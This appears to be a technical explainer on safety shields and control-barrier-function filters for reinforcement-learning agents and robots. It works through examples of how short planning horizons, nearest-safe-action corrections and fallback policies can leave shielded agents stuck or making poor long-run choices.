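# Short-sighted behaviour in shielded agents: how planning horizons shape long-run outcomes under safety constraints

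## What a safety shield does and what it means to plan ahead

A safety shield checks each action of an autonomous agent while the agent is running, and blocks or replaces actions that could lead to harm. The agent might be a delivery drone, a warehouse robot or a self-driving car. It usually makes its everyday decisions using reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning that finds by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid a crash, either while it learns or afterwards. The shield is a separate component, simple enough for engineers to prove things about. Control engineers call it a safety filter. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) argues that controllers built from data need one in open environments, because learning methods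 give few formal guarantees.

A shield only blocks unsafe actions. Even with a flawless shield, an agent can wait forever in front of an obstacle, drive in circles, or give up on a task it could have finished, because the better route lowers its reward at first and it doesn't plan far enough ahead to count the later gain. This is usually called myopia. It breaks no safety rule, so it never triggers the shield.

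### States, rewards and returns

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and gives the agent a reward, a single number that may be negative. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that still matters.

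*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes an office robot that collects empty cans. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) go back and recharge. Searching brings in more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and if the battery runs flat, the robot receives a reward of −3 because somebody has to rescue it. Recharging gives a reward of 0. If only the next reward counts, recharging is never the best choice as long as waiting brings in any cans. It can still be the best choice overall, since a robot with a full battery can search without risk.

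The quantity the agent tries to make large, on average, is the return. It is the sum of all later rewards, each one reduced according to its delay:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the next reward counts in full, the second counts at 90 percent and the fourth at about 73 percent. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Tasks that end, such as a single trip through a maze, fit the same formula if every reward after the end is zero. Each trip is called an episode.

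A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. The Q-function of a policy gives the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \;\middle|\; S_t = s,\ A_t = a\right]$$

For the best possible policy, the Q-function (written Q*) has a useful property. Its value for an action equals the expected next reward plus γ times the value of the best action available afterwards:

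$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(S_{t+1},a') \;\middle|\; S_t = s,\ A_t = a\right]$$

An agent with an exact table of Q* would not need to plan. It could pick the available action with the highest value, because each value already accounts for all future rewards. Real agents have a learned approximation, a *value estimate*, which may be accurate in training conditions but not elsewhere. A new obstacle or a shield that was absent during training can make it inaccurate. The alternative is to simulate the next few steps with a model of the environment and add up the rewards, which requires choosing how many steps to simulate.

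### How a shield is built and where it sits

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted an idea that Bloem and others had proposed for reactive systems in general to learning agents. Their shield needs a safety specification, which states precisely in temporal logic what must never happen, and an abstraction, which is a coarse model of the environment with finitely many states. The abstraction can leave out details irrelevant to safety, but it must allow anything the real environment might do.

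An algorithm uses these two inputs to set up a game between the agent and the environment. The agent wins if it stays out of unsafe states forever. The review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes how to solve this game by working backwards. The algorithm first marks the unsafe states as dangerous. It then adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond with a move that leads to a dangerous state, and it repeats this step until there are no more states to add. The remaining states form the winning region. An action is safe if it leads into the winning region however the environment responds, and the shield permits exactly those actions.

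Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, up to 1 litre flows out, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to protect the hardware. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Opening it at 94 litres would cause no problem in the next second, but the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, and the tank can reach its limit if nobody draws water in that time. The game used to compute this shield has 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

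A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. Alshiekh and colleagues call this *preemptive* shielding, and others call it pre-shielding or action masking. The agent still makes the final choice, so what it has learned about long-run reward still determines which safe action it takes. The drawback is that the learning algorithm must accept a changing list of permitted actions, and not every algorithm has a version that does.

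In *post-posed* shielding, the agent proposes an action, and the shield then allows it or substitutes another. This works with almost any agent, including one that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy. But the shield chooses the substitute without any information about reward. In the original construction, the substitute is an "arbitrary but fixed" safe action. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list, from which the shield takes the first safe action. In one of their tests, on a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals learned the best path among the variants compared. Agents that proposed a single action or were penalised for unsafe proposals stayed safe but settled on a worse path. This is only one small grid, but it shows that safe behaviour can come with a poor long-run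 result.

Many shields draw their substitute from a *fallback policy*, a fixed and simple behaviour that engineers know to be safe, such as braking to a halt. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule like this, in slightly simplified notation:

$$a^{\text{safe}}(s,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if every possible next state lies in } D \\ \text{an action of the fallback policy} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

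Here D is the set of states from which the fallback policy can keep the agent safe from then on. The agent may take any action after which the fallback would still work. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* treats the fallback more as an emergency measure, such as braking or landing, for when the agent has ended up outside the winning region. A third method, action projection, has no fixed fallback and replaces the agent's proposed action with the closest safe one.

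*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reserves "shield" for devices computed from a finite abstraction and uses "safety filter" for those defined directly on the original system, which often has continuous positions and speeds. The distinction affects how the devices are computed much more than what happens to the agent, so "shield" can refer to both. *Safety with Agency* (2025) lists methods based on reachability, control barrier functions, model predictive control and Lyapunov functions. A reachability method computes a safe set in advance and then keeps the agent inside it, while a model predictive filter simulates the next stretch of motion each time the agent proposes an action. Shields can also be used for agents that don't control a physical machine. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes a hypothetical AI assistant whose filter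 changes its advice before it can cause an accident, so that the assistant specifies a microwave-safe bowl.

### Three lengths that are easy to confuse

Engineers speak of shields and planners alike as "looking ahead", and the phrase can refer to quite different lengths of time.

The *safety lookahead* is the number of future steps over which the shield checks for danger. For the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, it is in effect unlimited. At run time the shield checks only whether the next state is in the winning region, but the backward computation of that region has already accounted for dangers any number of steps ahead. When outcomes depend on chance, an unlimited check is often too strict to be useful, because a small risk repeated at every step will eventually lead to an accident. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore describes shields that bound the probability of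 an accident within h steps, where h might be the length of the mission, the battery life or the duration of a safety procedure. In its demonstration, a drone flies between buildings in gusty wind with h = 20. A shield that allowed a 3 percent risk over those 20 steps let the drone fly through a gap between the buildings, while one that allowed no risk made it take a longer route, which lowered its final reward.

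The *planning horizon* is the number of future steps whose rewards count when the agent (or the shield, if it selects the substitute) compares actions. In receding-horizon planning, a common approach, the agent plans several steps, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the new state. This lets the agent react to surprises, and it never commits to the later part of any plan.

Another quantity is the delay between a good choice and its reward, which is set by the task and not by the designer. If a detour takes thirty steps and the reward comes at the end, the delay is thirty steps, whichever shield and planner the agent uses.

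The discount factor also affects how much the future matters, but it reduces the weight of rewards gradually as they get further away, whereas a planning horizon excludes any reward beyond it, however large. Sutton and Barto call an agent with γ = 0 "myopic", since it maximises only the next reward. Jin and colleagues use the same word for a controller with a short prediction horizon, and this sense is more important for shields. A myopic agent in this sense chooses the option that brings the most reward within its planning horizon when another available option would bring more in the long run.

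A single parameter can set two of these lengths. In the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, N determines both how many steps of the agent's policy the shield verifies and how far ahead the algorithm simulates rewards. If raising N improves behaviour, that alone does not show which of the two was too short.

The two kinds of shortage lead to different failures. Too short a safety lookahead leads the agent into dead ends, which are states that are not yet failures but from which no action can prevent one. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge and well before any sensor could report a problem. A shield that checked only whether the next step takes the car over the edge would allow every action until no safe one was left. The shield can avoid this by checking further ahead, or by keeping the agent inside a set of states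 that some policy can stay in forever. The largest such set is called the *maximal safe set*.

A shielded agent with too short a planning horizon stays safe but ends up badly off. This is harder to notice than a safety violation, because the log of violations stays empty and the usual kind of safety specification cannot express the problem. Logicians call a property a safety property if a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to prove that the agent has violated it, as a collision does for collision avoidance. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is instead a *liveness* property. No finite stretch of behaviour can prove it violated, since a drone that has hovered for an hour might still set off in the next minute. Adding a deadline, such as "within 30 minutes", turns it into a safety property. A shield can also help by keeping the drone out of states from which it can no longer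 arrive, such as being far from its destination with an empty battery. Making the drone go there is more awkward. The shield would have to force particular actions, and as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out, it might do so too early, when the agent would have got there by itself.

So a longer shield lookahead does not make up for a short planning horizon, or vice versa. A shield with unlimited lookahead will let an agent stand still forever if standing still is safe. A planner with a very long horizon may count a large penalty for a crash, but it weighs that penalty against everything else it expects to gain, so it may still risk a crash.

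### The dock and the detour

A small example shows how the planning horizon determines the outcome. An obstacle blocks a robot's direct route to its goal. The shield rejects any move into the obstacle, which leaves two safe options. The robot can return to its dock, which earns 0 and ends the episode, or it can take a four-step detour that earns −1 on each of the first three steps and +10 on the fourth, when it reaches the goal. The discount factor is 0.9. The planner has no value estimate, so it treats everything beyond its horizon as worth zero.

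| Planning horizon | Calculation for the detour | Detour | Dock | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1.00 | 0 | dock |
| 2 | −1 − 0.9 | −1.90 | 0 | dock |
| 3 | −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 | −2.71 | 0 | dock |
| 4 | −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 | +4.58 | 0 | detour |

Only a planner that counts four rewards takes the detour. Extending the horizon from one step to three makes the detour look worse, because each extra step adds another loss and no gain. An engineer who tried only horizons of 1, 2 and 3 would have some reason to conclude, wrongly, that planning further ahead was pointless.

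The safety lookahead has no influence on any of this. Both options are safe, so a perfect shield passes both.

A robot that plans three steps ahead would finish the detour if it started one step along it. From there, with the dock still available for a reward of 0, it calculates a value of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2 for continuing. From the actual starting point, its first decision ends the episode, so planning again at every step does not help.

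The figure of 6.2 is the true long-run value of the state after the first step. If a planner looks only one step ahead but uses 6.2 as its value estimate for that state, it computes −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 4.58, the same score as the planner with a horizon of four. A longer search and a value estimate can therefore substitute for each other, at least when the estimate is accurate.

A low discount factor can make the robot seem short-sighted even when its horizon covers all four rewards. With γ below about 0.58, those rewards are discounted so heavily that the detour has a negative score, and the robot goes back to its dock. That decision is correct by the robot's own measure of the long run, and a longer horizon would not change it. Designers who dislike it have to change the discount factor or the rewards.

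Finally, the shield alone can cause the loss. Suppose the robot's policy predates the obstacle and proposes driving straight on. A post-posed shield rejects the move and substitutes its fallback policy. If that policy is "return to the dock", the episode ends with a reward of 0 when 4.58 was available. The *recovery regret* is the expected long-run reward lost by taking the shield's replacement instead of the best action. Here it is 4.58.

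Researchers have proposed four responses. The first is to plan further ahead, so that the shield simulates several safe continuations and compares their rewards before choosing a replacement action. The second is to keep the search short and add a learned estimate of the value of everything beyond it. Oh and colleagues propose a third, which is to train the agent with the shield in place so that it learns which actions lead to high reward when the shield can intervene. The fourth is to keep the horizon short on purpose, accepting some lost reward so that the agent does not plan far into the future.

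## How correcting one action at a time can leave an agent stuck

Sending a robot back to its dock abandons the rest of its task. Action projection instead replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one, preserving as much of the agent's choice as possible. But applying this rule at every instant can hold a robot in one spot forever, even if its controller would reach the goal from anywhere in an empty room.

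### The nearest safe action

Engineers often implement the rule with a *control barrier function*. They describe the machine by a state x, such as its position, and a control input u, such as a motor command. The state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f is the motion without any input and g describes the effect of the input. The barrier function h gives every state a number, which is negative in unsafe states, zero on the boundary and positive further inside the safe set. The shield limits how fast this number may fall:

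$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(x))$$

The left side is the rate of change of h, and α on the right is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often a constant a times h. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the boundary but not at all on it, so a machine that starts in the safe set stays there.

The agent's own controller, which engineers call the *nominal controller*, proposes an action k(x). At each instant the shield solves

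$$\min_{u}\; \lVert u-k(x)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the condition above.}$$

This is a quadratic program, because the objective is a squared distance and the condition is linear in u. Computers can solve such programs fast enough to run one in every control cycle. But the program does not include the reward or anything that happens after the current moment. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (Safari and Hoagg, 2026) calls this kind of optimisation "myopic", because it uses only the current state and ignores conflicts between safety and performance that develop later.

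### A disc, an ellipse and a wall

Suppose a robot on a flat floor sets its own velocity u, so its position x changes at rate u. Its goal is the origin, and its nominal controller is u = −x, which moves it straight towards the goal and slows it as it gets closer. A disc of radius 1 centred at (3, 0) blocks the path, and the barrier function is h = (x₁ − 3)² + x₂² − 1.

The robot approaches from the far side. At (5, 0) the controller commands a speed of 5. With α(h) = h, the condition there is 4u₁ ≥ −3, so the shield cuts the speed to 0.75. At (4.1, 0) it permits a speed of only about 0.1. At (4, 0), on the edge of the disc, the condition is u₁ ≥ 0 and the command is (−4, 0). Moving sideways would be safe, but any sideways velocity would take the action further from the command, so the nearest safe action is (0, 0) and the robot stops.

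A real robot never sits exactly on the axis, so what happens after a small sideways nudge ε matters more. Let D be the distance from the stopping point to the goal, and R the obstacle's radius of curvature there, meaning the radius of the circle that best fits its edge. After the nudge, the edge under the robot is tilted by an angle of about ε/R. Part of the pull towards the goal now points along the edge and away from the axis, with strength Dε/R. The controller also pulls the robot back towards the axis with strength ε. Together these give

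$$\dot{\varepsilon} = \left(\frac{D}{R}-1\right)\varepsilon$$

For the disc the rate is 4/1 − 1 = 3, so a nudge grows a hundredfold in about 1.5 time units, and the robot slides round the disc and drives on. For a flat wall at the same distance, R is infinite and the rate is −1, so the nudge dies away and the robot returns to its stopping point.

No controller can reach the goal if the wall is endless, so a fairer test is to stretch the disc sideways into an ellipse 2 units deep and 6 units wide.

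| Obstacle | R at (4, 0) | Growth rate of a nudge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc of radius 1 | 1 | +3 | robot slips free |
| Ellipse, 2 by 6 | 9 | −0.56 | robot returns to (4, 0) |
| Endless flat wall | infinite | −1 | robot returns to (4, 0) |

The robot could get round the ellipse by moving three units sideways, but the shield keeps it at (4, 0). Tracing the motion along the whole edge shows that a nudge must move the robot about 2.8 units sideways, almost to the tip, before it escapes. A disc can never trap this robot, because the goal must lie beyond the disc, which makes D larger than 2R and the growth rate larger than 1.

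### What researchers have proved

An equilibrium is a state in which the system stays at rest. It is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start nearby converge to it. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, proved that a popular controller can create such equilibria away from the goal. The controller combines the barrier with a control Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and is meant to decrease V. Its quadratic program treats the barrier as a hard constraint and the decrease of V as a soft one, so when the two conflict, the controller satisfies the barrier and relaxes the requirement that V decrease.

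For a robot that sets its own velocity, they derived a sufficient condition for an unwanted equilibrium to be stable:

$$H_V - c\,H_h > 0$$

H_V and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives of V and h, and c is the ratio of their gradients at the equilibrium. If V is half the squared distance to the goal, the condition fails for the disc above, where 1 − 4 = −3, and holds for the wall, where 1 − 0 = 1. The values −3 and 1 are the growth rates from the table with their signs reversed.

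In a simulation by Reis and colleagues, a round obstacle does trap the robot. The obstacle's centre is 3 units from the goal and its radius is 1.5, but V makes the controller pull six times as strongly sideways as along the line to the goal. That ratio of 6 exceeds D/R, which is 3 at the far side of the obstacle, so nudges die out and the robot stays stuck there. Even a trajectory that began at (4, 4), well clear of the obstacle, failed to reach the goal. To fix this, Reis and colleagues rotate V about the goal when the robot comes near the obstacle, so that the pull no longer points straight into the edge. They proved that this removes every equilibrium on the boundary if the barrier function is convex and the inputs can move the state in every direction.

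*On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) later extended the analysis to general systems of this form, locating all possible equilibria, and proposed a modified program. Reis and Aguiar (2024), in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, considered several obstacles at once and gave conditions under which the goal is the only stable equilibrium.

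*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed results for the shield itself, wrapped around a nominal controller that reaches the goal from everywhere. It shows that an unwanted equilibrium can occur only on the boundary of the safe set, at points where the shield's correction exactly cancels the motion under the nominal controller. Their locations do not depend on h or α, as long as h describes the same safe set, so an engineer cannot remove a trap by retuning the barrier.

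In the plane, they also counted the equilibria, assuming that each one is either stable or a saddle. A saddle attracts trajectories from one direction and repels them in another, as the stopping point behind the disc does. Around a single bounded obstacle, the number of unwanted equilibria is odd, with one more saddle than stable points. The disc has only one saddle, while the ellipse has a stable point at (4, 0) and a saddle about 2.8 units away on each side. If there are no limit cycles (closed loops that a trajectory repeats forever), at least one unwanted equilibrium must exist, because no smooth enough controller can bring the robot safely to the goal from every starting point. A lone saddle does little harm, since almost no starting points lead to it.

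If the safe set is bounded and connected, like a room, the number of equilibria is even and half of them are stable. Mestres and colleagues give the example of a round room with no obstacles. The nominal controller takes a wide, curving route to the goal, and at (3, 3) on the wall it commands a velocity of (9, 3), straight into the wall, although the goal is behind the robot. The robot stops there, and small nudges do not free it. In another example, a system with a single input gets caught inside a bowl-shaped obstacle. The trap exists under every linear nominal controller that would otherwise reach the goal, though a nonlinear one might avoid it.

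Besides getting stuck, a shielded system can drift off without limit. If the boundary of the safe set is bounded, a linear α with a steep enough slope keeps trajectories from any bounded starting region bounded. Without that assumption, there may be no remedy. For every linear system with fewer inputs than state variables, there is some safe set in which certain starting states lead off to infinity under any controller that keeps the system safe. In *When are safety filters safe?*, Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem, in which the shield keeps h positive while a part of the state that the barrier does not constrain grows without bound. In their examples, the shield causes this growth in systems that would otherwise have stayed bounded.

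A steep enough linear α rules out limit cycles in the plane but not in three dimensions. In the counterexample by Mestres and colleagues, a ball of radius 1 is centred 2 units from the goal, and the system turns about the axis as it approaches. One trajectory circles forever on the far side of the ball, whatever h and α the designer picks. This cycle is unstable, so a real robot would be unlikely to stay in it. A short calculation on the ball's surface shows that a robot slightly inside the circle drifts to the axis and stops, while one slightly outside passes the ball.

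### Chattering and running out of safe actions

In the idealised model, the corrected action varies continuously with the state, but on a real machine the measured state fluctuates. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes how small fluctuations near the boundary repeatedly switch the safety constraint on and off. The commands then jump back and forth at high frequency, which engineers call *chattering*, and this wears out the actuators and degrades performance.

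In one experiment, a drone swung less near its position limits when its shield minimised future corrections as well as the next one. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) reports five trials with a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, on a wave-shaped path that brought it near those limits. Both shields simulated future motion to check for safety, but the standard one minimised only the correction to the next action, while the new one minimised the corrections over ten steps. The average swing near the limits fell from 16.3 cm with the standard shield to 3.6 cm with the new one.

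A worse problem arises when the quadratic program has no solution. This cannot happen to the robot behind the disc, which can always choose zero velocity. It can happen to a machine with momentum and limited brakes. Take a cart that drives towards a wall at speed v, at distance d, and can brake at no more than 3 m/s². For such systems Choi and colleagues use a barrier condition with decay rates that the designer chooses. If both rates equal γ, the condition for the cart is

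$$\text{braking} \;\ge\; 2\gamma v - \gamma^2 d$$

With γ = 2, v = 6 m/s and d = 6 m, the required braking is zero, but even at its full braking of 3 m/s² the cart needs 6²/(2 × 3) = 6 m to stop. If it coasts any longer, it is in a dead end where it can no longer stop in time, and soon afterwards the required braking exceeds the cart's maximum. With γ = 1, the shield would have started to brake at 12 m and would never have needed more than about 2.2 m/s². Choi and colleagues write that higher rates make the constraint "less restrictive but more myopic".

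A designer therefore has to choose a barrier that can be enforced within the input limits in every state it allows. Safari and Hoagg note that existing ways to construct one work only for systems with few state variables or restricted dynamics. Several barriers can also conflict. Reis and Aguiar proved that, with unlimited inputs, their program always has a solution if there is only one barrier or if the system stays still without input. The proof does not cover a machine that keeps moving without input and has several obstacles to avoid.

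### Safety without progress

Defenders of these shields can reply that the shield is working as designed even when the robot gets stuck. The theorem behind it guarantees that the system never leaves the safe set, and a robot stopped behind an ellipse is still in that set. Reaching the goal is a liveness property, which the theorem does not cover. Leaving it out also keeps the shield simple and lets it work with many different controllers and tasks, as Choi and colleagues point out. A shield that had to guarantee arrival as well would need information about the goal.

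This is right about the theorem, but engineers may have proved that their nominal controller reaches the goal from everywhere, and that proof no longer applies once they add the shield. Getting stuck can also affect safety. Reis and Aguiar observe that a stable equilibrium can lie arbitrarily close to the unsafe set, so the system comes to rest near failure and designers have to add wide margins. They also describe a method that breaks deadlocks by slightly altering the safety constraints, which can let the system leave the safe set if the deadlock is on the boundary.

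### Which failures a longer horizon could cure

A longer safety lookahead would not help the robot behind the ellipse, because standing still at (4, 0) is safe forever and remains the closest safe action to the command. The shield would have to take into account the later consequences of its corrections. While the robot stands still, the shield overrides a command of size 4 at every instant, so the squared correction accumulates at 16 per unit of time indefinitely. A detour needs even larger corrections at first, but none once the robot is clear of the ellipse. A shield that minimises the total squared correction over a long enough period would therefore take the detour, and so would a planner that includes a large enough reward at the goal. Too short a period would include only the detour's large initial corrections, as in the earlier example of the dock and the detour.

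Safari and Hoagg built a controller that optimises performance and safety together over a finite horizon. Each plan must end in a known backup set, where the machine can remain safe. Under input limits, this requirement alone does not guarantee that the optimisation problem has a solution, so the controller can also adjust the length of its prediction window as it runs, which ensures that a solution always exists. In 100 simulated or physical trials of a wheeled robot in a dense environment, the controller reached the goal more often than three comparison methods and never violated a safety constraint. Those methods also planned ahead, two of them by pairing a barrier shield with a separate planner. The result is therefore stronger evidence for combining planning and safety in one optimisation than for the benefit of planning itself.

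Other failures come from the nominal controller, and a better controller fixes them without any lookahead. In the round room, u = −x would take the robot straight to the goal from any point, and the shield would never intervene. The round obstacle in the simulation of Reis and colleagues stops being a trap if the controller pulls equally in all directions, since the growth rate is then 3 − 1 = 2.

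There are also states from which no controller can recover. The cart will hit the wall if it is still moving at 6 m/s when it is less than 6 m away. Similarly, a system in a region where every safe trajectory goes to infinity will follow one of those trajectories. Planning further ahead helps only if it keeps the system from entering such states.

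## The case for a shield that plans several steps ahead

When a shield rejects an action, it can usually choose from several safe replacements, some of which lead to much more reward later than others. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found two common ways of choosing, which are to draw a safe action at random or to hand over to a failsafe controller. Neither takes reward into account. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, criticise such "task-oblivious" backup policies for slowing the agent's progress, and add a tree search with a value estimate.

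Jin and colleagues argue that the shield should simulate the outcomes of the safe actions and pick the one that brings the most reward over several steps. They think a longer horizon makes the controller less myopic. They also want the shield to step in earlier. A shield that acts only when the agent is about to do something unsafe can leave a robot oscillating at the edge of the safe region, or stuck short of its goal like the robot behind the ellipse.

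### How the algorithm works

The method builds on Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table with one value for every pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the entry for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\Big[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The learning rate η sets how far the entry moves. Jin and colleagues use a version called Dyna-Q, which also learns a model of the environment and applies the same update to steps it simulates with that model, so it needs less real experience.

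Their shield starts from a table that the agent has finished learning. At every time step it does the following.

1. It checks whether the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest value in the table, stays safe. With N = 0 the check covers the next action, with N = 1 the next two, and so on. If the policy passes, the agent takes its action, and the algorithm moves on to the next time step.
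2. If the policy fails, the algorithm copies the table entries for all states that the agent can reach within N + 1 steps.
3. It then simulates K single steps. For each one it picks a random state within N steps of the agent and an action there, corrects the action if the shield would reject it, gets the next state and the reward from the model, and updates the copy.
4. The agent takes the best action according to the copy, or a random action with probability ε. The shield checks this action as well and substitutes the fallback if it is unsafe.
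5. The algorithm discards the copy and begins again from the new state.

The correction in the third step brings the shield into the plan. Suppose the simulated agent tries to drive into an obstacle and the shield makes it stop. The algorithm records the result of stopping as the result of "drive on", because choosing that action now makes the agent stop. Each further simulated attempt uses a time step and makes no progress, so the value of driving on falls until another action looks better.

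The algorithm discards the copy because keeping the copy's changes would make it a single run of ordinary Dyna-Q, which is known to perform poorly when its model contains certain errors. Jin and colleagues have in mind errors that arise when an unsafe move later becomes safe. For example, an agent that had permanently lowered the value of going through a closed gate would be slow to use the gate once it opened.

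### When the plan is optimal

Jin and colleagues prove that the agent never violates a constraint if it starts in a state from which the fallback works, because it carries out only actions that the shield has verified. They argue more briefly for optimality. The simulation imitates retraining the agent with the shield in place, so the copied table should converge to the best values achievable under the shield, as Q-learning normally does.

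That holds only if the model is complete, the surroundings are static, and the learning parameters, including K, are suitable. N must also be large enough that one more step would add no new states. The surroundings have to be static because the shield checks simulated future states against the obstacles it currently detects.

The condition on N is hard to meet. Crossing an empty 7-by-7 grid from corner to corner takes 12 steps, so N would have to be at least 12 for an agent starting in one corner with its goal in the opposite one. Jin and colleagues tested N = 0, 1 and 2, partly because engineering constraints limit N in practice. With N = 1 the algorithm revises the values of at most 5 cells, and with N = 2 at most 13. The optimality argument therefore wouldn't explain good performance with N this small.

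### Two experiments on small grids

Both tests use grids of 6 by 6 or 7 by 7 cells. The agent observes only its own position and can move in four directions or stop. The reward is −1 for every time step, 50 for reaching the goal, and −50 for a collision. The agent trained for up to 2,000 episodes with a discount factor of 0.99, and chose half of its training actions at random so that its model would cover the grid well. Jin and colleagues then changed the grid without retraining the shielded agents.

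In the first test, new obstacles fill four cells across the route the agent had learned. Without a shield, the agent drives into them. A shield that replaces every unsafe action with "stop" keeps the agent safe but leaves it permanently stuck in front of the obstacles. With N = 0, the predictive shield keeps the agent moving, but after 30 time steps it is still moving in a small loop. With N = 1, the agent finds the way round the obstacles.

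In the second test, the learned route passes through a gate that was open during training but now stays closed until the third time step. The table gives the running time per step and the path length as a multiple of the shortest possible path, averaged over six starting cells.

| Method | Obstacles: path length | Obstacles: seconds per step | Gate: path length | Gate: seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
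| Agent retrained in the changed grid | 1.000 | 0.718 | 1.354 | 0.729 |
| Stop-only shield | never arrives | – | 1.000 | 0.747 |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | never arrives | – | 1.073 | 0.862 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.150 | 1.058 | 0.936 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.764 | 1.050 | 0.965 |

With the new obstacles, the agent fails at N = 0 and takes a nearly shortest path at N = 1. Raising N to 2 shortens the path by another 1.5 percent but takes 53 percent more computation per step. Even that gain is uncertain, because Jin and colleagues report no measure of spread and attribute the remaining detours to the agent's random actions. They write that the agent would take the shortest path if ε were zero and the horizon were long enough.

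The gate example supports their argument less well, because the simplest shield does best. The unshielded agent runs into the gate at time step 2, so the stop-only shield has to hold it there only briefly, and the agent is next to the gate when it opens. The planning shield's simulation assumes that the gate stays closed, so waiting adds a penalty of 1 per step and never brings any benefit. The shield therefore sends the agent towards the detour and turns it round at step 3.

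Waiting was the better choice because the delay happened to be short. Jin and colleagues calculate that if the gate stayed closed until step 7 or later, the agent should take the detour. The stop-only shield would still wait, as it did in front of obstacles that were never going to move.

N hardly matters at the gate, where even N = 0 comes within 8 percent of the shortest path. The shield helps there by checking the gate again at every step.

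The retrained agent's poor score of 1.354 is also weak evidence about retraining in general. The agent's state includes its position but not whether the gate is open, so its table has a single entry for going through the gate, open or closed. If it tends to arrive while the gate is closed, it will learn to stay away. An agent that could observe the gate and the time might well have learned to wait.

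### Why one extra step was enough

Jin and colleagues conclude that even short prediction horizons can be enough to find the best path. A corridor example small enough to work through by hand shows when this is true.

Suppose four cells lie in a row, with an exit to the goal at each end. As in the experiments, each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds 50, but here there is no discounting. The agent trained with both exits open, so in its table the end cells are worth 49 and the two middle cells 48. Now something blocks the left exit, and the agent starts beside it in cell 1. The fallback is to stop.

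With N = 0, the shield rejects the move through the exit, and the algorithm updates only the values for cell 1. Trying the exit now amounts to stopping, so moving right to cell 2 becomes the best choice. In cell 2, the greedy policy moves left again because cell 1 is still worth 49 in the table. The shield allows this move because it is safe, so the agent goes back and forth between the two cells forever.

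With N = 1, the check in cell 2 covers two actions, and the second would take the agent through the blocked exit. The policy fails the check, so the algorithm revises cells 1, 2 and 3 together. The value of cell 1 drops to 46 while cell 3 stays at 48, so the agent moves right. It then follows the original table out from cell 3.

The simulation in cell 2 doesn't reach the goal, which is three steps away. A planner that counted only the next two rewards would find −1 and −1 in both directions, which gives no basis for choosing between them. The agent goes the right way because its table already lists cell 4 as worth 49, and that value is still accurate after the new obstacle appears. The agents in the experiments had the same advantage, since half of their training actions were random and they had learned about cells far from their usual route. So the first experiment is evidence for combining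 a short search with good long-run values, but it doesn't show that a short search would be enough without them.

The required N depends on how many of the old values the obstacle has made wrong. In a six-cell corridor, N = 1 fails. The agent reaches cell 3, where the next two greedy actions lead to cells 2 and 1. Both are safe, so the policy passes the check and the agent turns back. A six-cell corridor needs N = 2, and an eight-cell corridor needs N = 3. In grids of at most 49 cells, an agent rarely has to go far before it reaches a cell whose old value is still right. In a warehouse, one blocked aisle could make the old values wrong for hundreds of steps around it.

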